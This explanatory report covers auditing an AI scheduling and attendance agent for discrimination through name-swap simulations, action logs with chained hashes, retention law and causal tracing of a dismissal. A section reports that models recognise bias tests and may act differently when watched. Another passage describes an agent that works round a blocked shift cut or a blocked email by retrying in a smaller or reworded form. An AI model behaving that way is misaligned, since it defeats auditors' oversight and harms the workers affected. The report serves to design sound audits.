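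Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 American adults to make a total of 8,010 comparisons between two cases, choosing which more urgently needed review. People gave priority to high stakes, situations that many people face and cases where everyone in a group made the same choice, and less weight to the size of the gap. Some participants accepted a stereotype because it seemed true to life. When female characters set off a siren at the sight of a stranger sooner than male characters did, one participant objected to the portrayal and another called it realistic. A panel of managers could make the same mistake with an agent's results, so an employer should decide what size of gap requires action before anyone sees the results.

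### A simulated month at the retailer

No published benchmark seems to run an employment agent through weeks of linked actions, change only the workers' names and compare the totals. Some papers come close. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) describes a simulated workplace in which a boss agent repeatedly assigns tasks to other agents. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) reports demographic bias when models pick software teams and divide up the work. *StaffPro* (2025) describes a staffing agent tested on simulated workers and supervisors, which suggests that the necessary simulator is feasible.

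The retailer could build the missing test around one shop with 40 workers. Each worker's file lists their job, contracted hours, availability and attendance history. The agent runs with its real instructions, model and memory, but its tools change a copy of the rota, clock and payroll. Over a simulated month, it handles about 200 cases, such as late arrivals, missed clock-outs and requests to swap shifts. The auditor then adds up each worker's hours, unpaid wages and points.

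The events can't follow a fixed script, because the agent's decisions affect them. Instead, the simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each worker and day, and reuses it in every run. At the earlier rates of lateness (5% for early shifts and 1% for others), a worker who draws 0.03 for Tuesday is late if the agent has put her on an early shift and on time otherwise. Luck is then the same in every run, but the agent's rota still affects who is late.

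Simulated workers also have to answer the agent's messages. If a language model writes their replies, it shouldn't see their names, or its own bias could enter the results.

The names should swap between two halves of the staff. In the first run, half the files have group A names and the other half group B names. The second run reverses them. Suppose the first half would normally work 98 hours a month and the second half 102, because they offer more hours. The agent adds an hour for a group A name and takes one away for a group B name:

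First run: 99 hours for A, 101 for B, so B is 2 hours ahead

Second run: 103 hours for A, 97 for B, so B is 6 hours behind

Average: B is 2 hours behind

An auditor who saw only the first run might think the agent favours group B. Averaging the two runs cancels the difference between the files. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake in a side experiment, where Black-named candidates seemed to do worse under new wording. Those candidates had received different applications, and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers compared matching applications.

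Each pair of runs should use new names, so that one unusual name can't determine the result. A second version of the test could check for adverse impact from neutral rules by giving workers in group B more of the circumstances common in that group, such as long bus journeys or a Saturday Sabbath.

### How many runs the test needs

Two runs with identical names will rarely end with identical totals. In AgentFairBench, Llama repeated its yes-or-no decision only 99.5% of the time, even with its randomness setting at zero. If an agent were that consistent and took 160 actions in a month, the chance that two runs matched throughout would be 0.995¹⁶⁰, or 45%. One changed shift in the first week also changes what the agent reads in the second week, so the runs can differ even more.

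The auditor therefore needs a noise floor for the whole month. This comes from running the month repeatedly with the same names and measuring how much the gap between the two halves varies. Suppose its standard deviation is 3 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs roughly this many swapped pairs:

Pairs = 7.85 × (3² ÷ 2) ÷ gap²

The cost depends on how much text the model reads. Suppose each of the 200 cases takes five calls, the model reads 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each call, and a million tokens cost $1. A run then costs $10, not counting the model's much shorter output.

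| Gap in monthly hours | Swapped pairs | Runs | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (2%) | 9 | 18 | $180 |
| 1 hour (1%) | 36 | 72 | $720 |
| 0.5 hours (0.5%) | 142 | 284 | $2,840 |

Another 30 unchanged runs to measure the noise floor would add $300. AgentFairBench costs less, at about $2.20 for 1,080 short calls to Haiku, but most of the expense of a simulated month would be the staff time to build it. Once the simulation was built, the retailer could repeat the test whenever it changed the agent's model or instructions.

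An auditor who tests six name groups must compare their spread with the spread of six equally sized groups in unchanged runs, or they will repeat the error in the AgentFairBench draft. The test also needs a planted bias, such as a rule in the simulator that removes two hours from everyone with a group B name. If the test misses the planted bias, its failure to find any other bias is weak evidence that there is none. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered 0.48 of a planted disparity of 0.50, but couldn't reliably detect planted disparities of 0.10 or less.

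In a one-month simulation, the whole shop would collect only 13 attendance points, at about four per worker a year. The auditor could start some workers on eight or nine points to see whom the agent pushes over the limit, and run a few simulations for a full year to let feedback build up.

### If the agent recognises the test

Models often recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, and later asked what the request had been for. Without hints, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models divide charitable aid, gaps between groups in dollar awards were three to four times larger when the comparison was disguised in this way.

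The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), prompts that looked more like gender-bias tests shifted older models towards neutral pronouns. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced a different bias, one that came from the models' own values. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Telling a model that it is being evaluated may work partly as an instruction to behave well.

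The agent is less likely to recognize the simulated month as a test, because it never sees the same worker under two names. It could still recognize the test from tidy records, round clock times or an absence of typing errors. Files based on real records, with identifying details removed, would be more convincing.

The auditor can ask the model afterwards, in a separate session, what the work appeared to be for. The question should be open-ended. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of answers, models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised comparisons and for 74% of similar comparisons with no group difference.

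In a few extra runs, the auditor could tell the agent that it is being tested. If the gap between groups shrinks, the agent behaves differently when it knows about the test, and finding no gap in the ordinary runs is less reassuring. The auditor should also check that the agent excuses lateness and corrects pay about as often in the simulation as it does in the shop. If it doesn't, the auditor may have to report that the test was inconclusive. One outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

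## What the log must record

An auditor can use a simulated month to see how an agent might treat workers, but needs the action log to see how it has treated real ones. The log is useful only if the employer's software stores the right details when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably add them later.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that leaving out a single field can make a rule impossible to check, however many actions the log contains. Suppose the invented retailer requires a manager's approval for any shift cut of more than two hours. If the log has no field for approvals, a complete list of cuts won't show whether the agent followed the rule.

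*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier study that checked existing agent logs against a set of rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the checker could do little more than flag risky kinds of action.

### A complete entry

In this entry, the retailer's agent predicts a quiet Thursday afternoon and cuts one worker's shift by two hours. The codes and values are invented.

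| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and case number | E-112047, case C-054871 | Whether any entries are missing |
| Worker code | W-0417 | Whose yearly account the change belongs in |
| Time | Tuesday 17 November 2026, 14:05 | How much notice the worker had (46 hours) |
| Trigger | New sales forecast for Thursday afternoon | Why the agent opened the case |
| Records read | Forecast F-3310; Thursday's rota, version 7; attendance totals for W-0417 (4 points), W-0388 (2) and W-0502 (1) | What the agent knew, and whether it was correct |
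| Policy text and version | Rota rule 6.2, version 14: "If sales will be low, shorten the shift of the worker with the most attendance points." | Whether the agent followed the rule in force that day |
| Model and instructions | Model A, 20 October release (requested and used); instructions, version 31 | Which version of the agent made the change |
| Tool call | `change_shift(worker: W-0417, date: 2026-11-19, end: 15:00)`; result: success | What the agent asked the software to do |
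| Value before | 12:00–17:00, 5 hours, $100 | What the worker would have earned |
| Value after | 12:00–15:00, 3 hours, $60 | How much she lost |
| Human approval | Not required for cuts of up to two hours; manager M-022 set this limit on 1 September | Who let the agent act alone |
| Earlier action | E-107160, attendance point on 3 November | What led to this change |
| Message to worker | Text sent at 14:06 | Whether she had a chance to object |
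| Hash of previous entry | 7c1e…a9 | Whether the entries are still in order |
| Hash of this entry | d402…5f | Whether anyone has edited it |

The employer's software should write the log entry, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The software can also store the model's explanation, but an auditor should treat the explanation only as the model's account.

The log needs version numbers because records such as the rota keep changing, and so do the agent's instructions. An auditor who opens Thursday's rota in December will see only the shortened shift. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends giving every prompt, tool definition and safety policy a version number, and recording who changed it and when. The software then needs to store each version only once.

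The log must also keep the text the model received. When a file is too long, software often replaces older parts with a summary. In one set of tests Shah and Kathrotia cite, such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. A note that a worker can't work Saturdays might therefore be in her file but missing from what the agent read.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) is a proposed log format for agents that write software. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, which can differ if the provider updates a model without changing its name.

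The software should also log the requests it refuses. Suppose the agent tries to cut an employee's hours by three, the software blocks the request because no manager has approved it, and the agent then cuts them by two. If the log contains only the second request, the change looks routine. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent tries again with different wording.

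If a manager approves a change, the entry must record the manager's code, the time and the exact change. Shah and Kathrotia's format also records how many times the software has used each approval, so an auditor would notice if one approval had covered 40 shift changes.

### When the agent changes nothing

In the earlier payroll example, the agent left 40 of group B's underpayments uncorrected. The log should record which of these cases the agent had opened.

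When the agent checks a record and changes nothing, the software can store the same fields as for a shift change, with identical values before and after and the agent's conclusion, such as "pay correct". The auditor can find other cases where the agent made no change by comparing the log with the recalculated pay.

When the log has no entry for an event, the event may not have happened, or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that marking the start and end of each phase may help distinguish the two. The retailer's software could write an opening entry when a trigger arrives and a closing entry when the agent finishes. If an opening entry has no closing one, the agent may have crashed or part of the log may be missing.

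The log should also include workers whom the agent considered but took no action on. In the sample entry, the attendance totals show that W-0388 and W-0502 could have lost hours instead. For a shift offer, the log must list everyone who was eligible, including those the agent didn't text, or the auditor can't calculate the rate at which each group received offers.

Software teams often save money by keeping only a sample of their logs. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, flags this as a fault. If the retailer kept a random 10% of entries, it would have a record of, on average, one of the ten attendance points that led to a dismissal.

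A full log would not take much space. Suppose the agent opens 62,500 cases a year to take its 50,000 actions, and each case needs five model calls of 10,000 tokens each. The agent would then read about 200 kilobytes of text per case, or about 50 gigabytes over four years, which fits on a cheap memory card.

### OpenTelemetry and W3C PROV

The retailer can use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives programs a common way to record what they do, instead of inventing its own format. Its basic unit is a span, which records one step, such as reading a rota, with its start and end times. Each span also includes the number of the step that called it, so an auditor can reconstruct a whole task as a tree, called a trace.

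OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for AI agents, such as the agent's version, the model requested and the model that generated the response. The agent's instructions and messages are "opt-in", so the software doesn't record them unless someone turns recording on. The AI fields are still in development and may change.

TinyFish, an AI agent company, argues in *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* that the format is better suited to developers looking for bugs than to auditors. It has fields for a tool's arguments and result but none for whether a policy allowed the call or a person approved it. A trace usually covers a single task, so the attendance point on 3 November and the shift cut on 17 November would be in different traces, and the retailer's software would have to link them.

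W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is better suited to such links. It describes the origin of data in terms of entities, such as a rota, activities, such as a shift change, and agents, which are the people, organisations or programs responsible. Part of the sample entry could look like this:

- The shift change used version 7 of the rota and the workers' attendance totals.
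- The shift change generated version 8 of the rota.
- The AI agent carried out the change on behalf of the retailer.

PROV can connect actions across tasks by recording, for example, an attendance total as the output of one activity and an input to another two weeks later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this field, also recommends connecting each tool's sources, arguments and outputs with whatever later uses them. The retailer can use PROV to attach a plan, such as rota rule 6.2, to an activity. But PROV has no standard terms for a worker's loss, a manager's refusal or a decision to do nothing.

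*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes some of the missing fields, including handovers of authority, points where a person checks the work, and the owner of the final decision. The paper illustrates them with an invented hiring process, so they still need testing on a stream of small actions.

Basic tracing can be quick to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports that one company installed an open-source tool in about 32 person-hours. But the tool's log identified only the customer organisation using the AI, not the person overseeing it.

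### How chained hashes reveal edits

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash. In a chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

Hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If a manager later edits the sample entry to make the shift end at 16:00, the text no longer matches its hash. If the manager recalculates the hash, it no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so the manager also has to recalculate the hash of that entry and of every later one.

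For a log of this size, a computer could do that in seconds. Shah and Kathrotia exclude this threat from their design by assuming that the operator can't rewrite the whole store. But at the retailer, the operator is the employer, which may have the strongest reason to change an entry. The retailer could guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor or a union every evening. The hash contains no readable information about workers, but anyone who has it can detect a later change to the entries it covers. An edit made before the hash is sent could still go unnoticed.

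A chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about digital signatures, which show who produced a record and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is accurate or complete. A signature also doesn't stop someone from deleting the record. An auditor still has to compare the log with other evidence, such as door passes.

Logging need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report that a program called Aegis, which checks each tool call and writes a signed and chained log entry, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

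The employer may eventually have to delete personal data, and deleting data stored in the chain would break it. The employer can instead keep personal details in a separate store and put only their hash in the chain. An ordinary hash of a worker code gives little protection, because anyone could hash all 1,000 codes and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which can't be computed without a secret. If each entry has its own secret, the employer can delete that entry's details and secret together without breaking the chain.

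### Keeping group data apart

The log identifies workers by code and omits their race, religion and other protected characteristics. The personnel department keeps the list that matches codes to names. As suggested earlier, an outside body holds workers' answers to questions about these characteristics, filed under the same codes. Once a year, the retailer sends the outside body each worker's account so that it can match the accounts to the answers and run the tests. Managers see only the group results, and the agent has no tool that can read the answers.

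Complete separation is difficult. American employers must record each hourly worker's sex, hours and pay, according to the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #21* (2008). The law doesn't prescribe a format, so the retailer can leave workers' sex out of the payroll tables that the agent reads. The retailer can also keep names, messages and leave requests, which can reveal a worker's group, in a restricted store that the auditor opens only for selected cases.

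Even group averages can reveal individuals' data. Suppose a group of five workers averages 4.0 attendance points. One leaves, and the next report gives an average of 3.0 for the other four. If nobody's points have changed, the total has fallen from 20 to 12, so the worker who left had eight. The outside body can prevent this by not publishing figures for very small groups, though it should still test those groups and warn the retailer if it finds a problem.

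### How long employers must keep records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, which probably include the retailer's agent. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't specify most of the fields in the sample entry. The article's only list of specific fields applies to remote biometric identification. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log might satisfy part of this duty and still be useless for showing that a person could oversee a decision.

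Employers and vendors must both keep these logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*; Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). For employment systems, both duties start on 2 December 2027. But people affected by certain decisions have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026 (Mahale, 2026, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*). During the 16 months between these dates, a worker can ask for an explanation, but the Act does not yet require the logs that would support it.

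California's civil-rights rules raised the minimum retention period for personnel records from two years to four. These records include data that an automated system uses or produces, and data used to customise it for an employer, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). The four years run from the date of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later, according to the California Employers Association's *AI and Employee Data* (2026).

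| Law | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
| California civil-rights rules | Personnel records and automated-decision data | Four years |
| US federal wage law | Payroll records | Three years |
| US federal wage law | Time cards, schedules, additions to and deductions from pay | Two years |
| California wage law | Pay records | Three years |

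Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) describes keeping California pay records for at least four years as prudent, because workers have that long to bring some wage claims.

Six months is too short for harm that builds up over a year or more. If a worker collects ten attendance points evenly over 12 months, the log entries for about half of them could be gone by the time she is dismissed. For the part-time worker who lost $4,000 through 100 shift cuts over two years, the log would cover only the last 25 cuts, worth $1,000. But the AI Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could decide that an agent working with yearly totals needs a longer one.

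The American two-year minimum for keeping schedules is better but can still be too short. If the part-time worker filed a discrimination charge 300 days after her last cut, the employer might already have discarded the schedules for the first 41 cuts. California's four-year minimum would cover all 100. But its rule doesn't list the fields a log must have, and an employer can't keep a record of why a shift was cut if its software never made one.

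The retailer should keep each entry for as long as a later action may depend on it, and then until the deadline for challenging that action has passed. An attendance point from January can contribute to a dismissal in December, so the retailer should keep the January entry for as long as it keeps the dismissal file.

### Who may see the log

The employer and the vendor may each have part of the log. For example, the retailer's software may hold the rota and approvals while the vendor has the model's replies. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that the complete decision may not be in any single log. The AI Act requires each company to retain only the logs under its control, so the vendor could delete its part after six months. Data Protection Report advises California employers to consider contracts that make vendors keep or return the data. The vendor needs technical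 details to fix faults, but it rarely needs workers' names or messages.

An outside auditor needs the whole log, with workers identified by code, plus the full text of selected cases. The agent should see only the records it needs for each case. Otherwise it might read its own old remarks about a worker and treat them as evidence.

A worker should be able to see every entry about herself, including the policy and the earlier action. In Europe, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, as the Uber drivers did. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies have no shared way to assemble records split between them. California's SB 947 will give her only a description of the data behind a disciplinary decision. Clockspot's *Recordkeeping Requirements by State* says California employers have 21 days to respond to an employee's request for pay records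 and face a $750 penalty if they don't comply.

The sample entry also includes two colleagues' attendance totals. The retailer could replace their codes with "colleague 1" and "colleague 2" before showing her the entry. She could then check that she had the most points, though in a small shop she might guess who the others were.

Unions have weaker rights to the log. The AI Act's duty to inform workers' representatives doesn't require employers to hand over the log. In the United States, a union can request information relevant to bargaining or a grievance. But in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court let a company withhold individual employees' test scores unless those employees consented. The retailer could give a union the daily hashes and totals for groups of employees without raising the same problem.

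US wage inspectors may examine payroll records and ask the employer to do calculations from them. Under the AI Act, employers must cooperate with the authorities, and vendors must provide the logs they control if an authority makes a reasoned request.

### Surveillance and lawsuits

A full log is a form of surveillance. With 62,500 cases a year and 1,000 workers, the retailer would have about 250 cases on each long-serving worker after four years. These could record illnesses, family problems, requests for time to pray and how quickly the worker answers messages. A manager could search the log for people who complain about their pay. Managers would be under surveillance too, and *Engaged AI Governance* warns that identifying individual reviewers may conflict with data privacy.

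The timekeeping and payroll systems already contain much of this information. The log adds what the agent did with it, which can help protect privacy. If the agent opened a medical note to arrange a shift swap, the log would show this, and the retailer could block the agent's access to such notes. But a log that gathers everything in one place is easier to search and more damaging if someone steals it. The retailer can reduce this risk by putting references to records in the main log, restricting access to the full text and recording every search. The retailer should also ban managers from using the log to assess staff. In California, the retailer probably can't delete the data early, because the four-year rule covers data that the system used.

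Employers worry that a detailed log gives workers' lawyers evidence for a case, but they also need evidence to defend themselves. Linklaters points out that the defence in an employment case often depends heavily on a paper trail, and Littler advises employers using agents to preserve the record. Without a log, the retailer would struggle to show that it cut a shift because of a sales forecast. Under SB 947, it may also have to prove that a person corroborated a disciplinary decision.

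Poor records can count against an employer in wage cases as well. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that if an employer hasn't kept proper time records, workers can prove their unpaid hours by reasonable inference. The employer then has to produce evidence against their estimate.

These arguments are most convincing for an employer whose agent works properly. If the agent is biased, a full log helps workers win, so the employer has a reason to record as little as the law allows. Workers therefore can't depend on employers to keep such logs voluntarily.

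## Tracing a harm back to the actions that caused it

Group statistics can show that the invented retailer's agent gives one group more attendance points, but not why a particular employee lost her job. To find that out, an auditor starts from the harm, follows the log's links backwards and draws the chain of actions that led to it. The auditor then replays the case with one action removed or changed to see whether the harm still occurs.

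### From a dismissal back to a sales forecast

Real retailers have limits like the invented retailer's ten points a year. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Target is starting to track employees’ unexcused lateness and absences* that the American chain dismisses staff at 12 points.

Carla, an invented employee, has nine points on Monday 9 November 2026. That morning the agent forecasts a busy Wednesday and moves the start of her Wednesday shift from 13:00 to 9:00. It texts her about the change, but the message fails because her file contains an old phone number. On Wednesday she doesn't clock in at 9:00, so the agent records an absence without notice and adds her tenth point. She arrives at 12:55 for the shift she knew about. On Friday a manager approves her dismissal.

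The auditor reconstructs these events in the opposite order:

| What happened | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| Friday: a manager approves the dismissal | Carla's total of ten points |
| Wednesday: the total reaches ten | Wednesday's absence and nine earlier points |
| Wednesday: the agent marks Carla absent | The new rota and the lack of a clock-in |
| Monday: the text to Carla fails | The shift change and an old phone number |
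| Monday: the agent moves Carla's shift | A new sales forecast |
| March: the agent adds one of the nine earlier points | An entry reading "absent, no notice" |

The March entry is a second error, because family-leave law protected that absence. An auditor who read only November's entries would have missed it. The auditor finds it by following the links, after opening fewer than 20 entries in a log that records about 62,500 cases a year.

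The log doesn't connect the failed text to the absence, because the agent never checked whether the message had arrived. To find this gap, the auditor has to list everything that happened to the shift between Monday and Wednesday and ask Carla what she knew.

A link can also suggest a causal connection that didn't exist. For example, a link may show that the agent read the sales forecast before it moved a shift, but the agent might have moved the shift anyway.

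### Replaying Carla's week

To replay the week, the auditor restores the records as they stood on Monday morning and connects the agent to a copy of the retailer's software, as in the simulated month. The auditor then changes one thing and lets the rest of the week change with it. If Carla's shift stays at 13:00, for example, the replay must not include an absence at 9:00. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the test the same way for AI agents in general, as correcting one step and letting the run continue from there.

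The agent's actions vary between runs, so suppose the auditor runs each version 50 times:

| What the auditor changes | Replays that end in dismissal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 (92%) |
| Carla's shift stays at 13:00 | 0 |
| The text reaches Carla | 4 (8%) |
| The agent checks for failed texts before it marks anyone absent | 10 (20%) |
| The March point disappears | 0 |

In the four unchanged replays without a dismissal, the agent moves a different worker's shift. The result for the text depends on an assumption about how often Carla could have come in at 9:00 with two days' notice. That number isn't in the log, so the auditor has to ask her.

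With 50 replays of each version, the margin of error on the effect of the failed text is about 11 percentage points either way. That is small compared with a fall from 92% to 8%, but 50 replays are too few to detect a change that prevents one dismissal in 20.

Carla would have kept her job if any one of her ten points had been removed, including the eight valid ones, so removing an action isn't always the right comparison. The auditor should instead ask what would have happened if the agent had followed the facts and the rules at each step. The March point and Wednesday's absence were errors by that test. Moving the shift also helped cause the dismissal, but the agent was allowed to move it.

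### When several actions share the blame

Correcting the March point lowers the dismissal rate by 92 percentage points, and delivering the text lowers it by 84. These effects add up to 176 percentage points, although there were only 92 to explain, because Carla loses her job only if the March point is wrong and the text isn't delivered.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 92 percentage points between the two errors without counting any of them twice. It averages the effect of correcting each error over both orders in which the auditor could correct them. The dismissal rate is 92% with both errors, 8% with only the March point, and 0% with only the failed text or with neither error.

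March point: (92 − 0) if corrected first, (8 − 0) if corrected second; average 50

Failed text: (92 − 8) if corrected first, (0 − 0) if corrected second; average 42

The retailer can use these shares to decide what to fix, but they don't establish who was at fault. They also change if the auditor adds another error to the list. Each added error doubles the number of combinations to test. Ten errors have 1,024 combinations, so replaying each combination 50 times would take 51,200 runs.

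Testing one error at a time can also lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that none of the errors caused the harm. Suppose workers lose their jobs at ten points and Carla had 11, two of them wrongful. Removing either wrongful point would still leave her with ten, so neither replay would change the outcome. Removing both would leave her with nine, and she would keep her job. An auditor should therefore begin by correcting all the known errors together.

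According to Fortune (2026), Amazon traced one incident to an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an out-of-date internal wiki. The incident had nothing to do with personnel, but it shows how several causes can combine. An accurate wiki, a more careful agent or a more sceptical engineer might each have prevented it. If investigators had named only the agent, the wiki would have stayed out of date.

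### If the model has gone

A replay needs the same model, instructions, memory and records as the original case. The retailer can store all of these except the model, which usually runs on its provider's computers. If the provider has retired that version by the time Carla complains, the auditor can test only its successor. The successor might phone her when the text fails, but that wouldn't show what the old model would have done. Even while a model is still available, its provider may withdraw a setting that controls how much its answers vary.

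The auditor can still replay the steps that ordinary software handled, such as adding up Carla's points. If the auditor deletes the March point, Carla has nine points on Wednesday and the retailer's rule doesn't dismiss her. The auditor needs the model only for steps where the agent had a choice, such as whose shift to move.

The retailer could ask its vendor to give several months' notice before withdrawing a model, and use that time to replay any open dismissal cases. It could also use a model whose weights it can download and keep.

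### Who decided at Andon Market

Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs, an AI research startup, opened in April 2026. It put an agent called Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, in charge of stock, prices and staff. On 14 August, Andon Labs wrote that Luna had decided to fire an employee, as far as it knew the first time an AI boss had done so. Press reports of the company's account give this sequence:

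1. Luna writes a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness can lead to dismissal.
2. The handbook disappears from Luna's memory.
3. An employee is late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally records six of these and lets the other 11 pass.
4. Andon Labs staff tell Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee is the right fit.
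5. Luna finds the handbook and proposes a milder step.
6. Staff point out that the employee has already had several formal talks, including a written warning.
7. Luna recommends dismissal. It also offers an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
8. People at Andon Labs review the recommendation and carry out the dismissal.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) gives the handbook's terms and the wording of the staff's request. The details of Luna's six records and its reversal come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that a person delivered the news because Luna had concluded it should come in a conversation.

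The answer to who decided seems to depend on how much of this sequence a reader sees. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, an AI-generated entry in a public list of AI incidents, attributes the dismissal to the AI in its opening line but later mentions that people were involved in the final decision. The last two steps alone suggest that Luna proposed the dismissal and people approved it. The full sequence shows that staff also raised the question, and that Luna did not initially propose dismissal. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, had the impression that the staff had led Luna to its decision.

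The auditor can apply the same test as in Carla's case and ask what would probably have happened without each step:

| Step | Who acted | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the handbook | Luna's memory system | A formal warning much earlier |
| Asking Luna to find the rules | Staff | No dismissal, at least for a while |
| Pointing out the earlier talks | Staff | A caution or a warning |
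| Recommending dismissal | Luna | Staff could still have dismissed the employee |
| Carrying out the dismissal | Staff | The employee keeps the job |

Andon Labs, which legally employs the shop's workers, therefore dismissed this worker on a recommendation it had prompted Luna to make. Luna's part still mattered, because it recommended dismissal even though it had a milder option. The company has openly acknowledged its own part, writing that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

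The published accounts disagree on points that an action log would settle. The Star reports that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an outsider wouldn't know which model to replay. The Next Web also describes months of progressive warnings and extra training. But TechFeed reports that Andon Labs had earlier found that Luna and Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm, had issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The two accounts may cover different periods. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes Luna's first proposal as a formal warning, whereas TechFeed calls it a verbal caution.

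These details affect whether the dismissal was fair. Under the handbook, a formal written warning should have come well before dismissal. An employee whose boss ignores 11 late arrivals may also conclude that lateness doesn't matter much.

Lateness may not have been the only cause. Barmann reports that the employee bought snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission. Luna's recommendation also cited breaches of spending rules and failure to follow instructions. A replay with only the lateness in the file could show whether lateness alone was enough.

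Andon Labs did replay the case, though for a different purpose. According to TechFeed, it gave the same scenario to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Because models differ this much, it would be hard to replay this case with a substitute for a retired model. But three runs are little evidence about any one model. A model that recommends dismissal only 37% of the time would still do so in all three runs about one time in 20.

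Those replays changed the model but kept the rest of the scenario the same. To learn how much the staff's messages mattered, Andon Labs would have to remove them and see whether Luna ever raised the subject on its own.

Replaying a decision with one input changed can show how that input affects the outcome. Andon Labs replayed the hiring decision that followed an employee's dismissal. All 21 runs recommended hiring an applicant with several warning signs. When the company reminded the models of the dismissed employee's conduct, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first.

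### Software that looks for the faulty step

Tracing Carla's case by hand might take an auditor a day. Researchers are trying to automate this work, which they call failure attribution. A program is given the record of a task that an AI system got wrong and has to identify the step that caused the failure.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines that step as the earliest error whose correction would have reversed the outcome, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. In Carla's case, the first definition identifies the March point. The second identifies the manager's approval on Friday, because the manager could have refused until then. The retailer needs both answers to know which rule to fix and when it last could have stopped the dismissal.

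Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It has 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, each labelled with the decisive error. The best method in the study identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2%. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the agents in these runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

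*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can score well on identifying the agent responsible for a failure but badly on identifying the step, because an agent may act many times in a run. The retailer has only one agent, so a program could identify the right agent every time without the auditor learning anything.

Later methods did better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025) instructed a language model to work out hidden causes, propose a correction and predict whether it would have prevented the failure. This method found the step that caused the failure in 47% of runs by automatically assembled teams, up from 17% with simpler instructions. For a hand-designed team, accuracy rose from 12% to 29%. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) used a small specialised program, which found the step more accurately than language models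 did on Who&When and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

*DCFA* (2026) notes that existing methods also get worse on long records, and proposes following the dependencies between steps, much as the auditor did for Carla. These test tasks are single assignments, but a record of ten attendance points can span a year.

Most of this research also looks for a single cause. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, says the answer is usually one agent and one step but could be extended to several interacting causes. *ASCon* (2026) does this by allowing several faulty agents in a run, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. That suits personnel cases better, because a dismissal can result from both a wrong phone number and an eight-month-old mistake about family leave.

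For now, these programs are best used to suggest steps for the auditor to check by replay. They also start from runs that someone already knows have failed, so at the retailer, somebody first has to notice that Carla's dismissal was wrong.

### Why an agent's reasons are weak evidence

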